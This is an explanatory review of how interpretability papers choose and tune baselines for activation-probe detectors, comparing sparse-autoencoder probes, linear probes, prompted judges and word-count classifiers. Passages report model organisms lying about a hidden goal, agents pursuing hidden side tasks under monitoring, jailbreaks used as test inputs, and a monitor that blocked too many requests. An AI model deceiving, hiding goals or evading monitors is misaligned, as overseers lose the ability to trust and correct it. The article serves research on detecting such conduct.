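# How Interpretability Papers Choose, Tune and Report Baselines for Detection

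## What a detection result claims and what a baseline is for

In research on large language models, a detector is a program that scores each text for some property, such as whether an answer is a lie, a request is harmful or a stated fact is invented. Developers want detectors because people can't read everything a widely used model writes. Some detectors come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Papers in that field often report that a detector built on a model's internals does better than some existing method, called the baseline. The size of the reported gain depends as much on the baseline as on the new detector, so a researcher who picks a poor baseline, or sets up a good one carelessly, can report a large gain for a mediocre detector.

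### Activations, probes and their rivals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations (2,048 of them in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model). A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model over them, saves the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to the labels, without changing the model.

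The simplest kind, the linear probe, averages the activations over the tokens (or takes only those of the last token), multiplies each of the *d* resulting numbers by a learned weight and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares a probe that uses this formula with three others. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token. A cosine similarity probe learns no weights and measures whether a text's activations point more towards the average of the positive examples or the average of the negative ones. A sparse autoencoder probe uses a separate network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. The researcher picks the features that differ most between the two classes and fits the same linear formula to them.

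Probes are white-box methods because they need the internals of the monitored model. Black-box methods work from text or, at most, put questions to the monitored model. The usual ones are the prompted judge, a language model that answers in words whether a text has the property, with no training for the task; the fine-tuned classifier, a language model trained further on labelled examples; and the surface-text baseline, a simple classifier on word counts or text length. The surface-text baseline can be built almost the same way as a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, both are linear classifiers and differ only in their input, which is activations for the probe and counts of the words in the prompt for the baseline.

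### Two ways to score a detector

Suppose two detectors have scored nine answers, four of them lies. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lie | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | lie | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | lie | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | lie | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | honest | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 6 | honest | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 7 | honest | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | honest | 0.10 | 0.15 |
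| 9 | honest | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Four lies and five honest answers make 20 pairs. With detector A, the lies at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all five honest answers, the lie at 0.60 outscores four, and the lie at 0.30 outscores three. The lie scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. With detector B, the four lies outscore five, four, four and four honest answers, which also makes 17 pairs and an AUROC of 0.85.

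To use a detector, though, someone has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. If no honest answer may set it off, detector A catches two of the four lies and detector B only one. If one honest answer in five may set it off, A catches three and B catches all four. So even when two detectors have the same AUROC, which one is better can depend on how many false alarms the user will accept. Papers on monitoring therefore often add the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of real cases caught when one harmless case in a hundred raises an alarm. Nine answers are far too few to measure this, and even a hundred harmless ones would give an unreliable estimate. Such a strict limit makes sense when nearly all traffic is harmless. Among a million conversations with a hundred bad ones, a 1% false positive rate still means about 10,000 false alarms.

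### Four claims and the rival each one needs

A sentence like "our probe detects deception with an AUROC of 0.95" can be used to support at least four different claims. Papers tend to conflate them, although evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

| Claim | What it asserts | Rival it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations hold something about the property that the surface of the text lacks | A surface-text baseline on the same text |
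| Performance | The probe detects the property better than other available means | The best prompted judge or fine-tuned classifier |
| Cost | The probe does about as well for less money or computing | Rivals along the whole cost range |
| Technique | A new interpretability method gets more out of activations than simpler uses of them | A plain linear probe on the same activations |

The information claim needs careful wording, because in its literal form it is usually false. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that a model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure. Write *S* for the sentence, *R* for the activations, *T* for the property and *I* for mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

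I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

since processing can lose information about *T* but never add any. For BERT, a language model of the time, they proved that the two sides are equal, on the mild assumption that no two sentences get identical activations. What a model can do is make information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues granted this, and added that they knew of hardly any attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously. A surface-text baseline is a rough substitute for such a definition. If a linear classifier on word counts does as well as a linear classifier on activations, the model's processing has not made the property noticeably easier to find.

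A test by Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives an idea of how much this matters. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and trained probes on its activations just before the first word of the answer. On questions about events before the model's training cutoff, a probe predicted with 84.8% accuracy whether the answer would be correct. Always guessing the commoner outcome gives 52.7%, so the margin looks like 32.1 points. Kazei then fitted classifiers that had only features of the question, and the best of them reached 81.8%. That leaves 3.0 points, less than the typical variation between the parts of the data used for testing. (This best classifier also had a human label for the expected difficulty of the question, but numeric features of the wording alone already gave 81.1%.)

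The result was different for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe scored 89.4%, compared with 73.2% for guessing and 82.0% for word counts. Its margin was therefore 16.2 points over guessing but only 7.4 over word counts, which is still about four times the variation between test parts. Kazei's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so that information must be somewhere in its activations, whereas correctness depends on the world and need not be represented in the model. This seems right, and it means the information claim can hold for one property and fail for a closely related one, even with the same model and questions.

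The surface classifier should also get all the text that the model has processed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially afterwards. But the word counts came from the input, and by the later point the model had also processed its own reasoning. A comparison meant to show that the later activations hold more information than the text should include word counts from that reasoning too.

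Activations can hold information that the text lacks in one case, when the label depends on which model is speaking. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so someone who has only the transcripts cannot tell which denials are lies. A probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. The inequality above still holds, because it concerns a single fixed model and here the difference lies in the weights.

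For the performance claim, a rival is anything a developer could deploy instead of the probe, regardless of how it works or how large it is. Hollinsworth and colleagues make this claim for SHADE-Arena, a set of test environments in which an AI agent gets an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user never asked for. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On a similar benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The researchers gave the monitors the agent's actions but not its reasoning, because they expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide in future models. The headline comparison on the model Qwen3.5-397B also leaves out monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, which blocked too many of the requests. With a lead of 0.01 or less, a single stronger rival could reverse the order, so it is safest to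 conclude only that the probe beat the action-only monitors the researchers could run.

A claim that a probe costs less is easier to support in one respect, because the probe only has to match the baseline's performance. Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the monitored model already computes while it answers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes for cyber-attack requests did about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and better than the cheaper Flash Lite. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also included baselines of several sizes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Including cheaper baselines is important because a paper that compares its probe only with the most expensive judge leaves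 open whether a small fine-tuned classifier, or even word counts, would have worked well enough at nearly as low a cost.

Kramár and colleagues also make a technique claim. They designed new probes for very long inputs and, to test this claim, compared them with linear probes and other established designs on the same activations. A prompted judge would have been the wrong baseline. If a detector built on a sparse autoencoder beats a judge, the reason may be the sparse autoencoder or simply access to activations, in which case a plain linear probe would also have won. Only a comparison with a linear probe can distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a new method that beats a linear probe may still lose to a judge.

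### Weak-baseline inflation

The damage from a poor baseline has a simple definition. Weak-baseline inflation is the best attainable baseline score minus the reported baseline score. A reported gain then splits into two parts:

reported gain = (new method − best baseline) + (best baseline − reported baseline)

The second bracket is the inflation. Suppose a paper reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 beats a prompted judge with 0.85, a gain of 0.10. The judge is a mid-sized model with a one-line prompt. Adding a definition of deception to the prompt and scoring by the judge's probability of "yes" instead of a bare yes or no raises its AUROC to 0.91. A stronger model with the same prompt reaches 0.94. Against that baseline, the probe's gain is 0.01, so the other 0.09 was inflation. If a fine-tuned classifier then reaches 0.96, the inflation is 0.11 and the probe is behind by 0.01.

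These numbers are made up, but they illustrate two difficulties with the definition. First, nobody knows the best attainable score. Each better baseline raises the best known score, so any measured inflation is a lower bound, and in practice the fair standard is a baseline developed with as much care as the new method. Second, the best baseline depends on the claim. A well-built word-count classifier with an AUROC of 0.85 may be the right baseline for the information claim, with no inflation, but far too weak for the performance claim. The error can also favour the judge. If a sceptic spends a week on a judge's prompt and then compares the judge with one untuned probe, the probe is the weak baseline.

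### Controls and their history

Many papers print chance level, a probe trained on shuffled labels and a few other probes in the same table as their baselines. These are controls, which help show that an experiment works and what a probe's accuracy means. They cannot support the performance claim, because no developer would deploy either of the first two and the other probes may all be worse than a good judge.

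The gap between a control and a rival can be large. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) trained probes on a small Llama model to tell which of ten emotions a short description expresses. A probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6% accuracy, close to the 10.0% expected by chance, so the procedure does not produce accuracy when the labels are meaningless. A word-count classifier got 54.6% and the best probe got 63.6%, which is 53.6 points above chance and 9.0 points above word counts. The paper studied how the model represents emotion and did not need a prompted judge, so how one would do on the same descriptions is unknown.

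Probes were first used for that kind of purpose. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to follow how a network gets from pixels to categories. They likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, yet in ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the end, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. They also found that layers with random weights, before any training, already cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so high probe accuracy did not prove that a network had learned anything.

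In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this worry by measuring selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in all sentences, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's category. A linear probe and a small neural network did almost equally well on the real task, scoring 97.2% and 97.3%. The neural network was much better at memorising the random categories, scoring 92.8% on the control task against the linear probe's 71.2%, so its selectivity was only 4.5, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

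Researchers disagreed about how much selectivity should count. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which they considered part of knowing a language, and argued for using the most accurate probe available, whatever its selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is stronger when the probe is used as a monitor, because a developer needs it to catch lies in new conversations, and high selectivity doesn't make up for missing most of them.

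Researchers still use control tasks for their original purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls them "a baseline for probe performance", which makes it easy to mistake a control for a competing method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to step-by-step reasoning by shuffling labels among activations from the same position in the chain, so that a probe gets no credit for detecting position. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, requires both a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of text. Adding this classifier makes the controls relevant to the information claim.

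The older literature treated strong text models as upper bounds rather than baselines. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists majority guessing and random features among the baselines. It calls a model trained specially for the task a "skyline", which indicates how far the probe is from the best possible result. This is sensible for studying representations, where a probe can score below the skyline without having failed. But when the same probe is offered as a lie detector, a developer could use the specially trained model instead, so the probe should be compared with that model as a baseline.

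## Comparing sparse autoencoders with plain linear probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-studied case of a technique claim. In 2025, two teams compared detectors built on SAE features with plain linear probes on the same activations and found no general advantage for SAEs. An advantage might be expected because many SAE features seem to match ideas that people can name, such as basketball or living rooms. The teams share two members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so their results are not fully independent, but later work by others mostly agrees with them.

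### How a detector on SAE features works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations for one token into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training uses no labels and optimizes for accurate rebuilding with few active features. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, each layer produces 3,584 numbers per token, while the available SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million features. A feature "fires" when its value is above zero, and researchers describe it by looking at the texts on which it fires.

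Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built their detectors in three steps:

1. Encode. They ran the model on each labelled text, took the activations of the last token and passed them through the encoder.
2. Select. For each feature they computed the average value on positive examples and on negative examples, and kept the *k* features with the largest difference between the two. They used *k* = 16 for probes that are easy to read and *k* = 128 for better performance.
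3. Fit. They trained a linear classifier on those *k* features, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.

The second step ignores differences in scale between features, a weakness that *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* acknowledges in its own use of the recipe. Suppose one feature averages 40 on spam and 38 on other email, while another averages 1 on spam and 0 on other email. The recipe ranks the first higher, although the second may separate the classes far better. This matters most when *k* is small, because the recipe selects both features when *k* is large.

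As the previous section explained, encoding can lose information about a property but never add any, so an SAE probe can outperform a linear probe only by learning better from limited data. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights. With few or misleading examples, many settings of those weights fit the training data equally well, including some that rely on an incidental cue such as punctuation. A probe restricted to 16 features, each standing for one concept, has fewer ways to make this mistake. The restriction should matter little with plenty of clean data, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage where the data were poor.

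### The test on 113 datasets

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, deliberately including hard ones. The tasks include judging whether a text contains a certain phrase, whether it is spam, whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the baselines did best.

The researchers trained five kinds of baseline classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression (a standard linear probe), logistic regression on activations compressed to a few main directions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each. For every task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data held back from training and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the procedure.

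gain = test AUROC of the pick from the larger pool − test AUROC of the pick from the baselines alone

The gain can be negative. If an SAE probe is chosen because it does slightly better than logistic regression on the validation data, but it scores 0.88 on the test data where logistic regression would have scored 0.90, the gain is −0.02. Choosing on validation data makes the test realistic, because a developer has to choose a method before seeing how it does on new data. It also guards against a common source of inflated results, training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

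This procedure assumes that the validation data resemble the test data. That assumption fails when the labels are wrong or the distribution shifts, so in those two regimes the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Regime | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
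| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes won on individual tasks, and the selection procedure picked them on up to 40 tasks in the difficult regimes, but they didn't help on average. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. The result at the smallest sizes therefore partly measures how much performance is lost by using an SAE probe by default. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the tie-breaking, since logistic regression also had the higher average in every regime when the researchers compared it with SAE probes directly,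 without a pool of methods to choose from.

The results under distribution shift were the most surprising, because concept-like features should have been most useful there. One task was to tell whether an English text contains the phrase "living room". A single feature, which fires on mentions of living rooms and parlours, did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. The feature's description was therefore accurate for English but misleading as a general account of the concept.

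Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, apart from a few tasks where SAE probes did unusually well. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### An advantage that shrank when the baseline improved

These results conflicted with earlier work at Anthropic. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting requests related to biological weapons. They used one dataset and drew on every token instead of only the last. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and did the same with each raw activation for the baseline.

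That looks like equal treatment, but it favours the SAE. A feature is usually zero and fires where its concept appears, so its maximum indicates whether the concept appears anywhere. A single raw activation mixes many unrelated things, and its maximum over a long text means little. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this baseline works poorly. They replaced it with an attention probe, which learns two lists of numbers, *q* and *v*. Writing x_t for the activations at token *t*,

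score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with weights a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The probe learns from *q* which tokens to look at and from *v* what to look for there. (Google DeepMind researchers have since developed probes of this family for production use.)

The comparison then had three stages, using a random selection of 60 tasks. SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when both sides used only the last token, and 19.6% when SAE probes could use all tokens but the baselines could not. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between the last token and all tokens, with attention probes among the baselines. More than half of the apparent wins in the second stage were therefore due to the weak baseline. SAE probes may still have some advantage, since 8.7% is higher than 2.2%, but on 60 tasks the difference is only about four wins.

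Kantamneni et al. suspected the same problem in a 2025 result by Gallifant et al., whose SAE probes used all tokens and beat baselines that used only one token. Gallifant et al. also reduced each feature to on or off, but Kantamneni et al. found that doing this made their own SAE probes worse.

In an early write-up covering about 60 datasets, the two lead researchers reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. When many labels were wrong, SAE probes won on more than 60% of the datasets. The researchers concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but withdrew that conclusion a few months later after using more datasets and a stricter procedure. They wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until someone worked hard on the baseline. The early write-up also shows that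 counting wins can mislead. With few examples, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses, so a respectable win rate was compatible with no benefit on average.

### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test on a single safety-relevant task. They trained probes to detect whether a user wants something harmful, including when the request comes with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They labeled these harmful requests "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked.

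The researchers used four jailbreaks in training and two others in the final test. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test included new versions of these, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals, and its prompts came from different datasets. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the shifted test set.

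A plain linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse under the shift, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat, so they trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

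To find out why, they trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE's decoder. If the SAE had kept everything relevant, these probes should have done as well as the original one. Performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the shifted test set, or 0.039 with the SAE trained on chat. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered much more for new prompts than for familiar ones, and an evaluation without a shifted test set would have missed most of the problem.

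This result has a limitation in the other direction. A baseline at 0.999 leaves no room for improvement, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or equal but could never have shown that they were better. It is good evidence that harmful intent doesn't require an SAE, and weaker evidence about harder properties. (The team did note that Apollo Research had found the same ordering for deceptive behaviour.)

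Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now. They thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They said the probing results alone would not have justified the change, which followed several other disappointments. For example, other groups had found that SAEs also failed to beat simpler methods at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them.

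### Layers, dictionaries and the results of 2026

Critics of the 113-task study objected to its use of a single layer throughout. A model might represent a concept with one or two clean features at layer 12 but only through thousands of weak signals at layer 20. A linear probe can combine those signals, but a probe limited to 16 SAE features cannot, so choosing the layer by baseline performance could put SAEs at a disadvantage.

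Spanioli and David (2026) give this objection some support in *GateWatch*. They built very small detectors out of logical rules over SAE features, such as "feature A or feature B, but not C", and tested them on 24 of the same tasks. Rules limited to the last token at layer 20 averaged 72.8% accuracy. Access to all 42 layers raised this to 77.1%, and access to all tokens to 79.3%. Only 2.7% of the features in the final rules came from layer 20.

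But the baselines in that study had access to only layer 20 and the last token, and the best activation probes still averaged 83.84%. With access to everything, the most accurate kind of rule reached 80.49% when limited to five logical operations, and only 0.28 points more when allowed ten. An SAE probe with access to all 16,384 features at layer 20 reached 81.66% and was less accurate than the activation probes on 21 of 24 tasks, so a small *k* does not explain the earlier results either. The rules had the highest accuracy of any method on 8 tasks, but Spanioli and David did not test whether they would keep that lead against activation probes with the same access.

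Most of the other new evidence points the same way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents decide to use tools, includes a preliminary comparison on two models. Probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every reported metric for both. The study uses SAE probes anyway because people can inspect their features, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents it as a gain in accuracy.

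Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic reading in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They reproduced the negative result on eight text datasets. With Pythia-70M, a very small model, SAE probes and linear probes tied at 92.21%. With Gemma-2-2B, SAE probes scored 94.63% and linear probes 95.62%. They then used artificial data, in which they knew the true concepts, to test whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was responsible. The dictionary is the set of directions in activation space that the SAE assigns to its features.

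When the researchers supplied the true dictionary and computed the active concepts separately for each input, a classifier on the result was about 97% accurate on combinations of concepts it had never seen together. The same procedure with a dictionary learned by an SAE did barely better than the SAE's own encoder, so the problem was mainly the dictionary. An older technique that learns the dictionary differently beat linear probes on new combinations by 92% to 83% when there were up to 500 concepts, but fell behind them when there were many more. On Gemma-2-2B it reached 95.79%, 0.17 points above the linear probe. That lead is very small and comes from tests without a shift, so the evidence for better dictionaries comes mostly from the artificial data.

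### Is detection a fair test?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have won these comparisons. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however well SAEs work, and the results would then be weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks also did not count a linear probe as an interpretability method unless someone examines the direction it finds. If an unexamined probe wins, that would show the task never needed interpretability.

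A member of the DeepMind team replied that if usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a narrow loss, but thought the wide gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept or that the model does not treat harmful intent as a single concept. Smith and colleagues conceded in their post that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe under distribution shift.

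In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, a perfect dictionary did generalise better, but the label depended on exactly one concept in the dictionary, which is the most favourable case possible. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once and on what a particular company counts as harmful, so Marks's doubt still applies to properties of that kind.

Marks proposed a different test: have people read the feature descriptions and remove the features that should be irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three shifted tasks, using a language model to read the descriptions. Removing the features it ranked lowest raised the AUROC on two of the tasks, by up to 0.024 and 0.052, but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The procedure was unlikely to work for living rooms because the feature with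 the most relevant description was the one that failed in French.

Other defenders of SAEs say their purpose is to find concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so a comparison that supplies them excludes the situation in which an SAE would be most useful. This is the strongest of the objections, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) now supports it. The paper describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. For one such method, switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. That is a large gain over the right baseline, although a detector at 0.806 would still miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

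*Qwen-Scope* (2026) makes a related claim, that a handful of SAE features can detect toxic text in several languages without further classifier training. However, choosing those features requires examples labelled toxic or clean, and a developer could use the same examples to train a linear probe. The result shows that the features are usable, but showing that they are better than the probe would require comparing the two.

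### Finding faults in datasets

Both 2025 teams found SAEs helpful for checking their data. In a dataset for training detectors to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best features fired mainly on full stops. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a detector could do well without learning anything about style. Another feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but it often did not match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or not. Many of the mismatched sentences, such as "He will can go", were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from CoLA's label for a quarter of them.

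Kantamneni and colleagues then reached the same findings without an SAE. They ran the linear probe for AI writing over more than two million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Where the linear probe for grammar most confidently contradicted the labels, the labels were mostly wrong. The single SAE feature scored higher than the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole corrected test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

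The advantage of SAEs was convenience. Descriptions of many features were already online, and these led the researchers to faults that they later confirmed with linear probes. A probe also gives one overall direction, so it may hide a fault that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. However, SAE features don't protect against such faults, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers built on them also pick up shortcuts in the training data.

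The DeepMind comparison benefited from this kind of checking. In an early version of its training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. A developer who has no SAE for the monitored model can still use another model's SAE to check the data before training a linear probe, because the faults are in the data.

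## Testing whether word statistics do as well

A researcher doesn't need an SAE or a probe to find faults like the full stops that gave away the ChatGPT texts. A simple classifier fitted to the words and characters of the texts can find them, and it also serves as the surface-text baseline for the information claim. In published comparisons, methods that use activations range from doing about as well as such baselines to doing clearly better, depending on what the label means and how carefully the researchers built both the method and the baseline.

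### Building the classifier

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. "How to kill a process" contains five single words and four 2-grams: "how to", "to kill", "kill a" and "a process". The researcher lists the n-grams in the training texts, usually leaving out those that appear in only one text, and describes every text by how often each listed n-gram occurs in it.

Raw counts give too much weight to words that occur everywhere. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this:

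weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the n-gram *t* occurs in text *d*, N is the number of training texts and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain *t*. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training prompts contain "the" and 10 contain "bomb". A prompt with three occurrences of "the" and one of "bomb" gets a weight of 3 × ln(1,000/900) = 0.32 for "the" and ln(1,000/10) = 4.61 for "bomb". (Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula.)

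The classifier is usually naive Bayes or logistic regression. Naive Bayes works on the counts and adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent:

score(d) = ln[P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ_t tf(t, d) × ln[P(t | harmful) / P(t | harmless)]

P(t | harmful) is the share of words in the harmful training texts that are *t*, with a small number added to every count so that no share is zero. If "bomb" is 200 times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds ln 200, or about 5.3, to the score. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum as a linear probe does, but with TF-IDF values in place of activations, and fits all the weights together. With 100,000 n-grams and a few thousand texts, it could memorise the training data, so it needs a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. The researcher tries several penalty strengths, keeps the one that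 does best on validation data, and only then scores the test data.

Everything else about the baseline should match the probe, including the labels and the training, validation and test split. Document frequencies have to come from the training texts alone, and near-copies of a text should all go in the same part of the split. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) kept all responses to the same prompt together for this reason. It also used more features than most papers, with 50,000 n-grams of one or two words and another 50,000 of three to five characters. Character n-grams help because many standard word counters discard punctuation, so a baseline using only their counts would miss a fault like the full stops.

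### A near tie on harmful requests

The best-known case for word statistics is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each experiment combined one harmful dataset with one ordinary one, used at most 500 prompts from each, and held back 20% for testing. The probes used the last token's activations in the last layer and were more than 98% accurate for every combination. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100% on the same splits, mostly above 95%.

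Wang and colleagues call these results comparable, which slightly overstates how well naive Bayes does, since a classifier with 95% accuracy makes five times as many errors as one with 99%. But when word counts get so close to a perfect score, the task is a weak test of what activations add.

The probes then failed on new datasets. In this test the ordinary training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. Accuracy on a set with only one class depends heavily on the threshold, so the results are easier to interpret as the share of prompts that the probe flagged:

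| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, which is worse than guessing at that threshold. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. A likely cause is the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier that only separated questions from instructions would do very well on the training datasets but classify harmful instructions as harmless. Probes on the first layer,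 where the model has done almost no processing, reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar data, which also suggests that the datasets differed in something very simple.

To test this kind of explanation, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, and the probes correctly classified 82.7% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

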